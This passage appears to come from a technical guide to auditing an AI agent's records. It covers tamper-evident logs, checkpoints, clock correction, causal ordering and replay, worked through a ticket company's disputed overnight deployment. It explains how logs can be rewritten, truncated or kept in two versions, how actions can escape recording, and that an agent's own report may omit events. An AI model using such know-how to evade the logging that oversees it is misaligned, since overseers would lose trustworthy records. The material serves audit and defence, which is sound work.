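and publishes $R$, the root. Changing any entry changes its digest, then the digest of its pair, then the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the digests $L_4$ and $P$. The auditor computes $L_3$ from the entry, joins it with $L_4$ to get $Q$, joins $P$ with $Q$, and compares the result with the published root. The company does not share the text of the other three entries. If the log doubles in length, the proof grows by only one digest, so it stays small even for millions of events.

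A consistency proof deals with truncation and rewriting. When the log had only three entries, its root was $H(P \,\|\, L_3)$, and suppose that the auditor wrote this value down. Later the company publishes $R$ for four entries. It now supplies $P$, $L_3$ and $L_4$, and the auditor does two calculations:

1. $H(P \,\|\, L_3)$ must equal the old root.
2. $H(P \,\|\, H(L_3 \,\|\, L_4))$ must equal the new root.

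If both match, the first three entries are the same in the old and the new log. A company that had altered entry 2 in between could not produce values that satisfy both equations. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives larger examples and shows that the same method works for logs of any length.

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs and show one to the customer and the other to the auditor. Each log is internally consistent, so neither person will notice the deception until they compare roots. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that once the operator has shown the customer a false root, the operator must keep up the deception indefinitely, because the customer will require every later root to extend that one. If the operator signed the roots, two contradictory ones are good evidence against the operator.

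These checks work only if someone asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach assume that the people who submit events pass each new root on to auditors immediately, and that at least one auditor is honest. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a certain entry can tamper with it unnoticed, however good the data structure is. Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 with the signing moved elsewhere, far more than one agent's tool calls require.

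### Who holds the checkpoint

A checkpoint should contain the head or the root, the number of entries and the time. It should go to someone whose copy neither the agent nor the operator can change. The choice of recipient depends on which parties might later disagree. The table below adapts Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison of several arrangements.

| Where the checkpoint goes | What the auditor has to trust | Where it is enough |
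|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage inside the company | The company | An internal review of an agent or a team |
| The other party, as a signed digest | The signing key, and the other party's copy | Two companies with a standing contract |
| A timestamping service | The service and its key | Parties who agreed on the service beforehand |
| A transparency log | The log's operator, and those who watch it | Parties who agreed on the log beforehand |
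| A public blockchain | That the chain stays available and unaltered | Parties who never agreed on anyone |

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour the blockchain for disputes between organisations. But they accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for partners who have agreed on one. At the ticket company, the developers are under suspicion but the security team is not, so a file that only the security team controls would have been enough.

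According to Brömme, an outside checkpoint establishes that the record existed in this form no later than the time of the checkpoint. It does not establish who wrote the record or whether it is true. Someone who has taken over the logging software can drop the real message and submit a harmless substitute, whose digest will always verify. Zhao notes that an event the harness never recorded leaves no trace in any chain or checkpoint.

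The interval between checkpoints also matters, because an editor can cut off or rewrite anything logged after the latest one. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, the software takes a checkpoint in every round of the agent's loop, so at most one round is exposed. A fixed schedule suits the ticket company less well, because with hourly checkpoints a deployment at 02:05 would be open to tampering until 03:00. Brömme suggests anchoring actions with serious consequences at once and routine ones in batches, which for this company would mean a checkpoint after each deployment. Someone outside also has to notice when a checkpoint doesn't arrive, since an operator who wants time to edit the log can delay it.

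Many auditors will find that nobody planned any checkpoints. They can then look for accidental ones, which are copies of the log that left the machine before the dispute. These could include a nightly backup in another team's storage, entries that a monitoring service received as the harness wrote them, or a log that a developer attached to an email on the morning of 15 September. A copy from 09:00 that agrees with the file from 17 September shortens the unprotected period from two days to about three hours.

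The ticket company's approval log, which the security team runs, contains another accidental checkpoint because the approval service recorded the identifier of the approved commit. Git identifies each commit by a digest that covers the saved files and the previous commit's identifier. This makes the version history a hash chain, so the recorded identifier covers the approved code and its whole history. If a developer had rewritten the history on 16 September to make the approved code look different, the rewritten commit would have a different identifier from the one in the log. However, many repositories still use SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same digest in 2017. Forging a match for an existing commit is much harder, and nobody has publicly done it.

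### How agent systems measure up

Nian and colleagues propose a scale with four levels for the integrity of an agent's records:

- Level 0, *none*: anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1, *append-only*: the storage doesn't allow deleting or reordering, but no digests tie the entries together.
- Level 2, *hash-chained*: changing one entry invalidates the links after it.
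- Level 3, *signed*: an outsider can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system.

The scale is useful for a first conversation with an operator, but it has no level for outside checkpoints, so an auditor should ask about them separately. A log that its own operator signs reaches Level 3, even though the operator can still shorten it or sign a rewritten version. In a dispute with that operator, a Level 2 log whose head a customer receives every hour is better evidence.

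Of the eleven earlier works that Nian and colleagues compared, only two protect their records cryptographically or in any other way that exposes tampering. One is the library by Ojewale and colleagues, which records the development and deployment of models more than the actions of agents. Three of the eleven are safety benchmarks that were not meant to preserve evidence, and none are commercial systems, so the comparison is a fair description of what researchers had worked on but weak evidence about what companies run.

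Overhead is probably not the reason for the neglect. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that combines nearly everything described so far and measured the overhead of each layer separately. For every agent action, it stores the requested tool call, the policy check, any human approval, what actually ran and what changed, along with the origin of the data, the code and the request. It chains the entries and, after every 100, closes an "epoch" by building a Merkle tree with root $M_t$. It then links the epochs with $R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$ and sends only the 32-byte $R_t$, not the content of the log, to a public blockchain.

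The tests ran the recorder 30 times per configuration on artificial workloads of 10,000 events. Each row of the table adds one layer to the row above, except that the structured format replaces the plain log. The times for slow cases are 99th percentiles, meaning that 99% of events took that long or less.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Slow cases | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
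| Structured entries in binary format | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Signed blockchain transaction | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

Compared with a plain log, the recorder adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper's summary says the full system adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those figures are totals. The slow cases come from closing an epoch, which happens once every hundred events and could run partly in the background in real use. On five recorded runs of a real coding agent, with 38 events in all, the extra time was about 14 microseconds. These delays would not be noticeable because a model takes seconds to answer.

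The tamper tests measured how often the checking program detected tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, including the last two.

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle tree | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

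Logs without a chain scored zero throughout, and there were no false alarms. The missing 10% is the last event in the log. Each entry in this recorder contains its predecessor's digest but not its own, so nothing in the chain covers the final entry. The Merkle tree does cover it, because the recorder had already sealed the last epoch, which included that event. The tree would not have protected an event in an unfinished epoch.

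The 100% detection figures confirm only that the program detects what it was designed to detect. The simulated attackers evidently did not recompute the later digests, since doing so would have hidden a change at any position from the plain chain. The tests also did not include a determined administrator. According to the paper, copies elsewhere are needed to detect whether the end of a log has been cut off after a break-in.

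Anchoring 100,000 events to a blockchain, with one anchor per 100 events, would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, someone would have up to 100 seconds to change a record before the next anchor. Anchoring every 10 events shortens this to 10 seconds and raises the cost on the secondary network to about $23. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing effort on a test network and calculated the prices from assumed fees. They argue for a blockchain without having tested it against a timestamping service or signed digests.

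### Erasing content and keeping the chain

A company will eventually have to delete some of the personal data in its agent logs, because a customer demands it or a retention period ends. Deleting a whole entry breaks the chain, whether the company or a tamperer does it. The log therefore needs to keep content separate from the start, as Sharif's format does, by putting only a digest of the content in the chained entry and storing the content itself elsewhere. The company can then erase the content without removing any value used in the chain formula.

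aiAuthZ works this way. When a retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content of the old rows, marks them as redacted, and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. It never deletes a row. An auditor can still verify the whole chain afterwards and can see which rows lost their content and when.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content and erase it by destroying keys, which also makes forgotten backup copies unreadable. Their recorder derives each event's key from a key for the epoch, and the epoch's key from a master secret. The company can therefore disclose three events out of a thousand by handing over three keys. Destroying only an event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the epoch's key can recompute the event's key, so the paper calls for destroying or replacing the epoch's key material. But by the paper's own formula, anyone with the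 master secret can recompute the epoch's key, so the company would have to destroy the master secret too, or delete the encrypted text. Whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law is an open question, and according to the paper the answer depends on the jurisdiction and the details.

After the content is erased, someone can still check a guess against the remaining digest, as with the deployment tool's arguments. If the content was a phone number, a program can try every possible number until one matches. To prevent this, the designer adds a long random value to the content before computing the digest and erases that value along with the content.

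With such a value in place, erasing an entry's content removes the information the auditor needs for replay. If the company erases the content of entry 2, the auditor can still show that the harness recorded a test run between the first commit and the deletion of the tests, and that nobody has replaced the entry since the checkpoint, but the log no longer contains the result of the run. An auditor who rebuilds a file by applying the agent's edits in order has to stop at the first edit whose text is missing, and can resume only where a later record contains the whole file. If someone else legitimately kept a copy of the erased content and its random value, the auditor can use the digest in the chain to show that the copy is genuine.

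An operator can also use permitted erasure to hide the removal of inconvenient evidence, so an auditor should look at the dates of the redactions as well as their number. Crosby and Wallach describe a tree in which the operator can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that the rule covered every deleted event. A simpler precaution is to compute a separate digest for each field. The ticket company could then erase a customer's name and keep the refund amount, which the auditor needs to check the refund.

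## Putting events from several logs in order

Once the auditor has checked the ticket company's logs for changes, they are still three separate files, and the claim "deployed after approval" depends on events in at least two of them. The obvious step is to merge all entries into one list and sort it by time. Around the deployment, the list looks like this:

| Time as logged | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
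| 02:14:10 | Harness | Deployment request sent |
| 02:14:12 | Harness | Response received |
| 02:15:00 | Approval service | Engineer approves the commit |
| 02:15:41 | Network gateway | Request to the deployment server |

The clocks behind this list are out of sync. The list shows the request reaching the gateway 89 seconds after the response came back, which is impossible. It also shows the agent deploying 50 seconds before anyone approved, but once the auditor corrects for the clock differences, the approval comes first. The correction takes only a few subtractions. Most of the work comes earlier, in making the entries comparable and finding out which of them describe the same action.

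### A common form for every entry

Investigators who examine computers for evidence have built merged timelines for years. In a 2024 poll, 80.3% of practitioners reported using timelines often or almost always, according to *SoK*, a survey of research on the method (Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025). Plaso is a well-known open-source tool for this, and its program log2timeline extracts the events it recognises from a file, a folder or a whole disk image. According to Plaso's *Using-log2timeline.md* (2019), log2timeline saves the events in a storage file with details of the collection. Another program, psort, then filters, sorts and exports them.

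Breitinger and colleagues define a timeline entry as a timestamp in a common format, the exact place it came from, and a context, meaning what the timestamp stands for. The context is easy to neglect, but some firewalls log a connection when it opens and others when it closes, so their timestamps for a ten-minute connection are ten minutes apart.

For agent logs, it helps to add the clock, the action and any identifier. The gateway's entry might then look like this:

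| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time as written | 2026-09-15 02:15:41 |
| Clock and time zone | Gateway, UTC |
| Meaning of the time | Request passes the gateway |
| Action | Request to the deployment server, 4.1 kB sent |
| Identifier | None |
| Source | gateway.log, line 20377, with the file's digest |

The source field lets anyone trace a timeline entry to its original line, and the file's digest links that line to the manifest. The auditor should also keep the time exactly as written, because the conversion may be wrong. For example, if the security team had exported its approvals in German summer time, the approval would appear at 04:15:00, two hours after the deployment. Any lines the conversion program can't read should go on a separate list, because otherwise they could be missing from the timeline without anyone noticing.

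Breitinger and colleagues insist that a log entry is distinct from the event it describes. An entry that reads "deploy: success" could also come from a server that accepted the request and then failed. Forensic tools sometimes obscure this distinction by displaying an interpretation as fact.

A timeline of a whole night can contain hundreds of thousands of entries, so investigators often export only part of it. The exercise in Portland State University's *Plaso* has students convert all times to UTC and export the 30 minutes on either side of a known moment. An auditor working with agent logs from several machines should estimate how far the clocks disagree before choosing how much time to export.

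### Duplicates, retries and restarts

Merging logs produces duplicate entries. The Plaso manual gives several reasons, including older snapshots on the same disk, which can contain the same log record. Plaso's psort tool removes duplicates by default but has an option to keep them. The manual's example output lists 23,157 duplicate removals for a store of 143,960 events, yet it lists 143,812 events as included, only 148 fewer than the store holds. The removal counter therefore doesn't equal the number of stored events missing from the export.

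Removing entries that look alike from an agent's logs is risky. If the response to the deployment request had not arrived and the harness had sent the request again, the log would contain two requests with the same tool and arguments, and the server might have carried out both. An agent that issues two €40 refunds to one customer within a second may also leave two identical lines. These are separate actions, and they may be the most important entries of the night for explaining the customers' complaints.

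Software can instead compare where records came from. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls and stores evidence of what happened. Each incoming event has an identity and a key from the system that supplied it, and the software stores the event only if that identity is new. So if the collector reads the same record twice, the software drops the second copy.

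This depends on each event having its own identifier. A harness that reuses a tool call's identifier for the retry would make two attempts look like one. An auditor working with files can instead treat two lines at different positions in one log as two records, whatever they contain, and the same line in a log and its backup as one record. The entry for that record keeps pointers to both the log and the backup.

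Even this rule fails when a harness resumes a run from a saved state, as many can after a crash. Suppose the ticket company's harness saved the state after step 40, the agent deployed at step 45, and the machine crashed at step 47. On restart, the harness might copy steps 1 to 40 into a new log and continue with a different step 41. The copied steps are duplicates even though they have new positions, so the auditor should keep one of each. The old steps 41 to 47 are not duplicates. They are missing from the resumed agent's transcript, but the deployment at step 45 still happened, so the timeline needs both branches and a note of where they separate. An auditor who used only the newest log would miss the deployment, and the agent's own report would probably omit it too.

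### Matching records of the same action

After removing duplicates, the auditor links records from different logs that describe one action. This is easy if the records share a correlation identifier.

Zhang and colleagues label each link in their data as exact, session-level or heuristic. These labels are useful in any timeline because they distinguish links made through a shared identifier from links based on a shared session or a plausible guess.

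Even exact links can be wrong. In an audit of runs on an agent harness called OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues matched all 37 real runs and 37 tool calls on the routes they covered to the harness's own records. But one malformed identifier had created an entry for a run that never took place. Checking only that every real run had a counterpart would not have revealed it, so the auditor should also look for entries that no other record supports.

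At the ticket company, the gateway's entry has no identifier because the gateway can't read the encrypted traffic. The auditor can only compare destination, size and approximate time, and time is a poor guide when the clocks are in doubt. If the harness log and the gateway log each contain one request to the deployment server that night, the auditor can match them by destination. If each log contains twenty, the auditor can compare the spacing. Requests 4, 19 and 65 seconds apart in one log should be about 4, 19 and 65 seconds apart in the other, however wrong either clock is.

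### Correcting the clocks

One matched request and its response are enough to bound the difference between two clocks. The harness sent the request at $s$ and received the response at $r$, both on its own clock. The gateway logged the request at $g$ on its clock. Let $d$ be the gateway's clock minus the harness's clock. The request must have left the harness before it reached the gateway, and the response must have come back afterwards. On the harness's clock, the request passed the gateway at $g - d$, so

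$$s \le g - d \le r, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad g - r \le d \le g - s.$$

With the logged times:

- lower bound: 02:15:41 − 02:14:12 = 89 seconds
- upper bound: 02:15:41 − 02:14:10 = 91 seconds

The gateway's clock was thus 89 to 91 seconds ahead of the harness's. The harness logged the deployment request at 02:14:10, so the auditor adds this offset and gets a gateway time between 02:15:39 and 02:15:41. The approval service uses the gateway's clock and logged the approval at 02:15:00, 39 to 41 seconds before the request. If the approval also names the deployed commit, the deployment complied with policy D-4.

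The result doesn't show that the agent waited for the approval. The policy requires only that an approval came earlier, and the agent might have deployed at 02:15:40 even if the engineer hadn't approved it.

The calculation treats whole seconds as exact. If the software cut off the fractions, each event could have happened up to a second later than logged. The difference would then be between 88 and 92 seconds, and the request would fall between 02:15:38 and 02:15:42, still well after the approval.

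The other assumptions need more care:

- *The two records describe the same request.* If the gateway's entry belonged to a different connection, the calculated difference would be meaningless.
- *The gateway stamped the request as it passed.* If it logs connections when they close, 02:15:41 may be later than the response, and the lower bound fails.
- *The clock difference was stable.* Computers regularly adjust their clocks to a time server, sometimes in one jump. For this pair of events, the gateway's clock must not have jumped between the approval and the request, and the harness's clock must have run normally for two seconds.
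- *The approval service and the gateway really share a clock.* Two machines that merely use the same time server may still differ slightly.

The conclusion depends little on the harness log, which sat on the developers' machine for two days. The approval and the gateway's entry use the same clock and are 41 seconds apart. The auditor needs the harness log only to identify the request and to show that it was sent at most two seconds before the response arrived. The clock difference is more useful for events that never passed through the gateway, such as edits and test runs.

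The auditor can use more request-response pairs to check whether the difference between the clocks was stable and to narrow its bounds. If the harness sent a status query at 02:20:31 and got its answer at 02:20:32, and the gateway logged the query at 02:22:01, the difference was then 89 to 90 seconds. A stable difference has to fit both this pair and the earlier one, so it lies between 89 and 90 seconds. If pairs from the evening gave 84 to 85 seconds and pairs from the morning gave 95 to 96, no single value would fit. Either one clock ran faster than the other or some pairs were matched wrongly. A steady increase over many pairs suggests that the clocks ran at different speeds, and the auditor would then estimate the difference at each event from the pairs nearest to it. If only one pair disagrees with the rest, that suggests it was matched wrongly.

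Sometimes the auditor has no such pairs, only the operator's statement that each clock is accurate to within a certain number of seconds. In that case, timestamps from different clocks prove an order only when they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' error limits, according to *SoK*, a survey of how intrusion detectors treat time (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026). If the ticket company could vouch for each clock only to within 60 seconds, the auditor would need a gap of more than 120 seconds, so the raw gap of 50 seconds between deployment and approval would not prove which came first. An auditor who sorted the events by raw time would have made a clear but false accusation.

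Clock errors of this size do occur. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, which found that only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Automatic synchronisation has probably improved that figure since, but an auditor shouldn't assume that it has corrected a particular machine's clock. The analysis software is unlikely to help either. Heinzl and Nissl found no stated limit for clock error in current detectors that trace how processes and files affect one another.

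### Order without clocks

Some events have a definite order whatever the clocks showed. In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation between events called "happened before":

1. If one process does $a$ and then $b$, then $a$ happened before $b$.
2. If $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt, then $a$ happened before $b$.
3. If $a$ happened before $b$ and $b$ happened before $c$, then $a$ happened before $c$.

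Two events are concurrent if the rules don't place either one before the other. They may have happened an hour apart, but no chain of messages connects them. The ordering these rules define is often called causal order, because one event can influence another only through such a chain.

The clock correction already relied on causal order. The auditor knew that the request passed the gateway between $s$ and $r$ because the harness had to send the request before it could pass the gateway, and the response came after that. In some cases, causal order makes the clocks unnecessary. If the harness had logged a reply from the approval service with an approval number, and then the deployment request, the approval would have to come first, because the service issued the number before the harness received it, and the harness sent the request after that. The engineer's approval also names the commit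 by its digest, so the commit must have existed before the approval.

Lamport also described a counter that is sent with each message, so that every event gets a number consistent with causal order. A later extension, the vector clock, keeps one counter per process and can also identify concurrent events. Both have to run while the system is working. If neither did, an auditor can rebuild the causal order only from records of what the components sent and received.

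The sequence numbers in the harness log show only the order in which the harness wrote the entries, even if a hash chain protects them. This is also the order of events if the harness does one thing at a time and logs each step immediately. Many agents, however, start sub-agents, which are further model runs that each handle part of the task. Suppose the ticket company's agent had one sub-agent run the tests while another edited the refund code, and the harness added each sub-agent's entries to the log when that sub-agent finished. The log might contain the test run as entries 300 to 340 and the edits as entries 341 to 372. Someone relying on the sequence numbers would conclude that the tests ran on the old code, but the two sub-agents worked at the same time, and the tests may have covered some, all or none of the edits.

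If each entry also records when the action occurred, the auditor can work out most of the order, since both sub-agents ran on the same machine. If the harness stamped only the time of writing, the auditor can prove much less about the order, though both pieces of work came after the main agent started the sub-agents and before it received their results. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish event time, which is when something occurred according to the recording component, from observation time, which is when the record reached the system that analyses it. A timeline should keep these in separate columns.

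AGATE's records show why both orders are useful. For one of the harnesses it supports, AGATE reads the harness's own database to recover sessions and messages that its live connection missed, so records can arrive well after the events. When Zhang and colleagues rebuild a run, they process events in stored order, which gives a fixed sequence for comparing the rebuilt state with the live one. But stored order depends partly on when records arrived, so the auditor can't treat it as chronological.

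Effects can also be late. In one OpenClaw run, Zhang and colleagues found an effect that came about 25 seconds after the tool had finished and had no entry in the log. So the response at 02:14:12 doesn't show when the ticket company's customers started getting the new version. If the server answers as soon as it accepts a request, the change comes later, and only the server's own log can show when.

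### Showing what remains uncertain

A timeline is more accurate if it gives each event an interval, from the earliest to the latest time the evidence allows, and a label for how the auditor arrived at it. An exact time in every row would hide the uncertainty. The table shows the minutes around the deployment on the gateway's clock, using the first bound of 89 to 91 seconds.

| Time on gateway's clock | Event | Record | Basis of the time |
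|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:49 to 02:14:51 | Test run ends | Harness | Corrected from 02:13:20 |
| 02:14:59 to 02:15:01 | Agent changes a server setting | Harness | Corrected from 02:13:30 |
| 02:15:00 | Engineer approves the commit | Approval service | Observed |
| 02:15:39 to 02:15:41 | Harness sends the deployment request | Harness | Corrected from 02:14:10 |
| 02:15:41 | Request passes the gateway | Gateway | Observed |
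| After 02:15:41 | New version goes into service | None | Inferred from the response |

An event comes before another if its latest possible time is earlier than the other's earliest possible time. By this rule, the test run ended before the approval. The changed setting and the approval have no provable order, because 02:15:00 lies inside the interval for the change. The table has to list one above the other, so the auditor should note beside them that their order is unknown. The narrower bound of 89 to 90 seconds doesn't settle the order, because the interval would then run from 02:14:59 to 02:15:00. A screenshot of the settings page in the approval request might settle it.

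Events can sometimes be put in order even when their time intervals overlap. The request's interval overlaps the gateway's entry at 02:15:41, but a request has to be sent before it can arrive, so the sending came first.

Not knowing the order of events matters only if the claim depends on it. To check, the auditor can apply the decision rule to every sequence the evidence allows. If the result is always the same, the auditor can tell whether the policy was followed without knowing the actual order. If the results differ, the claim is undecidable in Zhao's sense. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (2020), a paper on business processes, describes a more lenient check that accepts a case if at least one possible order conforms. That check may suit a company looking for improvements, but it would count every unclear deployment at the ticket company as approved.

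A timeline also stays provisional while records are still arriving. If the model provider's log arrives a week later, it can add events and narrow intervals. It may also overturn any finding that relies on something being missing from the earlier records.

### Leaving the work to a language model

An auditor with tens of thousands of log entries to order may want a language model to build the timeline. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for cyberattacks. It used 23 recorded attacks or incidents from Linux, Windows and cloud systems, each in three versions ranging from only the relevant records to a wide extract full of unrelated activity. This gave 69 cases with 849 steps in total. A model could search the records for up to 15 rounds and then had to submit the attacker's steps in order, citing the records for each.

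The best of six model configurations got only 39.6% of the steps right. The smaller models mostly failed because they found relevant records but didn't use them. The larger models used more of what they found, and their most common problem was putting it in order.

The scoring is strict because a step fails if it belongs to even one wrongly ordered pair. In one run, GPT-5.5 found all nine steps of an email fraud and cited the right record for each, but placed an attempt to guess passwords third instead of fifth. Three of the nine steps therefore failed, although 34 of the 36 pairs were in the right order. On long chains, GPT-5.5 ordered 90 to 97% of the comparable pairs correctly on average, so "39.6% of steps" doesn't mean the timelines were in random order. The strict scoring is reasonable for an auditor, since a single reversed pair can make an approved deployment look unapproved.

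The program around the model made a large difference. In a smaller test on 12 cases, GLM-5.2 ordered 76% of pairs correctly when it could only search the records, and 94% when the program also kept a structured draft of the chain and checked the evidence for it. Each case ran once per setup, and one author alone checked all the reference answers. The records come from attacks on computers, so the figures may not apply to agent logs. Newer models may also do better.

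The search tool in these tests returned records in order within each source, but the models had to merge the sources into one timeline themselves. Ordinary software does this without error once the times are corrected. A sensible division of work is to let a model suggest which records belong together, have a person or a program confirm the matches, and leave the sorting to code. If a model sorts the list, the auditor should compare the entries before and after to check that none are missing. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 left out at least one name in 42 of 200 trials when putting lists of US presidents in order.

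## Replaying the records and comparing the results

Once the entries are in order, the auditor can check whether they are consistent. If the log contains every edit that the agent made to a file, applying those edits in sequence should produce the file that the company deployed. If the log contains a request for permission, the rules in force and the answer, applying those rules to the request again should give the same answer. Log replay consists of many small calculations like these, and a program normally does them because one night can produce thousands of entries.

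### The replay loop

The program needs the ordered log, a saved starting state (such as the repository as it was at 22:00), and an update function that works out how each kind of entry changes the state. In outline, it works like this:

```
state = saved starting state
for each entry, in order:
    1. recompute the entry's digest
         no match with the stored digest: report and stop
    2. take the tool's result from the entry
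         result needed but missing: report and stop
    3. state = update(state, request, result)
    4. if anyone stored a snapshot or digest of the state
       at this point, compare it with the rebuilt state
         they differ: report this entry, both values and
         the last entry that matched, then stop
report "no difference" and the number of comparisons made
```

The update function only calculates. For an edit, it changes the text in its own copy of the file. For a refund, it adds a line to a list of refunds without contacting the payment tool.

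If the log lacks a response needed in step 2, such as the text of a web page that the agent read, stopping the replay shows exactly which response is missing. The auditor can then resume at the next complete snapshot and list the entries in between as unchecked. The program could download the page again instead, but the page may have changed since September, and the rebuilt timeline would then mix evidence from two dates without showing where.

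The safest way to block outside calls is to run the replay on a machine with no network connection and no passwords or keys, since the replay software may not block them itself. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, the mode in NovaFabric's October release that reruns a program with stored responses reports network connections but doesn't prevent them. Until the latest release, the recorder could also open connections itself. It checked tool arguments against a description of their permitted format, and if that description referred to a web address, it sent a request there, even at the setting meant for machines cut off from the network. A replay program that runs the same check could send such a request just by reading a record, and the agent under investigation may have written the address.

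The loop stops at the first difference because later states build on earlier ones, so one wrong line at entry 40 can cause 900 mismatches. Once the auditor has explained the first difference, the replay can restart from the stored snapshot and continue to the next one.

The loop can locate a problem more precisely when there are more stored values to compare with. A snapshot every 500 entries narrows the problem to a range of up to 500 entries, while a digest after every edit narrows it to one or two.

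### Three entries from the night

Suppose that the ticket company's refund software reads two amounts from a settings file:

```
booking_fee = 4.00
compensation = 4.00
```

The company keeps the booking fee when a customer cancels, and it pays the compensation when the organiser cancels. The agent's task that night included abolishing the fee. The replay reaches these three entries, with digests again shortened to four digits:

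| Entry | Request and result | Rebuilt file | Rebuilt digest | Stored digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | Read the file; both lines returned | Fee 4.00, compensation 4.00 | 3ae1 | 3ae1, from the previous commit |
| 119 | Replace "4.00" with "0.00"; "file updated" | Fee 0.00, compensation 4.00 | 77c0 | None |
| 120 | Save a commit; identifier returned | Unchanged | 77c0 | 19f4, from the new commit |

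All three entries pass step 1. Entry 118 matches, and entry 119 has nothing to compare with. At entry 120 the program stops and reports an expected value of 19f4, a rebuilt value of 77c0, and a last match at entry 118. When the auditor opens the file in the commit, both amounts are 0.00. Since that night, customers whose concerts were cancelled have been getting €4 too little, which would explain some of the complaints.

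The replay doesn't show who or what changed the second line. The most innocent explanation is that the agent's version of the editing tool may have replaced every "4.00", while the replay program replaced only the first. The auditor can get that version and run it on a copy of the two-line file on the disconnected machine. If the result has the digest 19f4, the agent's own edit removed the compensation, probably by accident.

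If the tool did replace only the first amount, the log is probably missing an event that changed the second line between the edit and the commit. The agent may have used a shell command whose effects the harness didn't record, or a developer logged in to the same machine may have changed the line. Unbroken entry numbers don't rule this out, because the harness numbers only the events it records. An investigator can check file modification times and the shell's own history for evidence of the change.

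The third possibility is *altered data*. Somebody may have rewritten entry 119 and the chain after it. Comparing them with a checkpoint from that night would reveal the change. Somebody could also have changed the file in the repository, but the commit identifier in the approval log rules that out here.

The program that reads the log can also cause false differences. JavaScript writes the number 4.0 as "4" and Python writes it as "4.0", so two correct programs can compute different digests from the same amount. Zhang and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they wrote the evidence software for AGATE in Python. They kept a fixed TypeScript version as a reference and added helper functions to reproduce its handling of text, numbers and JSON. An auditor can test for such errors with little effort by first replaying a stretch of log that nobody disputes. If differences appear there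 too, the replay program is probably causing them.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes control software for agents in different environments. For each action, the software recomputes the action's description, its risk rating, the policy that applied and a digest of the whole bundle, then compares them with the stored versions. Wang sorts replay failures into four classes.

| Class | What the replay finds | Possible causes |
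|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | A record that the replay needs is absent | Never recorded, deleted, or stored elsewhere |
| Manifest mismatch | The recomputed digest of the bundle differs | Altered data, or new software that writes the same data differently |
| Policy drift | The policy differs from the one stored with the action | Usually an ordinary update of the rules |
| Drifted risk result | The action now gets a materially different risk rating | New rating software, or different inputs |

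The right-hand column adds causes to Wang's list, which names only symptoms. The distinction between the two matters most for the second class, because an operator accused of tampering may only have updated a software library. "Materially" also needs a threshold, and Wang keeps the exact policy thresholds private.

### State, permissions and other policies

The settings file was easy to rebuild because the log contained the full text of the edit. An auditor can rebuild a database table the same way if each log entry contains the values written. The effects of a shell command are harder to rebuild. If the log contains only the command and "exit code 0", the update function can't determine which files changed, and the auditor has to take the state from the next snapshot. For systems outside the company, the replay shows only what their responses implied. For example, the response "Refund accepted"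 adds a refund to the rebuilt list even if the bank never paid it.

AGATE checks a whole run by comparing a graph built live with one rebuilt from the stored events. The live graph is built while the agent works. Its nodes include sessions, inputs, actions, effects and files, with links for relations such as "reads" and "writes". The replay starts from an empty graph, adds the retained events in stored order, and compares the digests of the two graphs, leaving out operational fields such as the time of the last rebuild. The digests matched in all 63 test scenarios that Zhang and colleagues ran on each of two agent harnesses. In an earlier test on a third harness, they compared 14 tables byte for byte. Thirteen were identical, and the other differed only in the time of the last rebuild. The replay handled 5,033 events in 0.24 seconds, so there is no need to check only a sample to save time.

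Both graphs come from the same stored events, so comparing them can reveal an update that the software lost, applied twice or applied in the wrong order, but not an event that never reached the store.

Replay can also recompute *permissions*. Faramesh, the software Fatmi describes, treats each decision as the result of a function:

$$d = \mathrm{Eval}(A, P, S)$$

Here $A$ is the proposed action in its standard form, $P$ the policy, $S$ the relevant state of the system, and $d$ the decision to permit, refuse or wait for a human. The function is deterministic, so the same three inputs always give the same decision. For the overnight deployment, $A$ would be "deploy this commit to production", $P$ would be version 2 of policy D-4, and $S$ would include the approvals on record at that moment. If the replay gives "refuse" but the log contains "permit", then somebody changed an input or the decision,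 or the software didn't apply its rules that night.

Faramesh's compact log entry for each decision contains a sequence number, a digest of the action, the policy version, a digest of the state, the decision, the time and the previous entry's digest. Recomputing a decision also requires the full action, policy text and state, so the company has to keep these for as long as it keeps the log. The log deliberately leaves out tool calls and their effects, so a successful replay shows that a deployment had permission but not that it took place.

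The same function can compute what a different policy would have decided. In Fatmi's worked trace, the original decision on an email was to wait for a human. Replaying it with the same inputs gives the same decision, while changing only the policy to a stricter one, or only the state, gives a refusal. Changing one input at a time shows which input made the difference.

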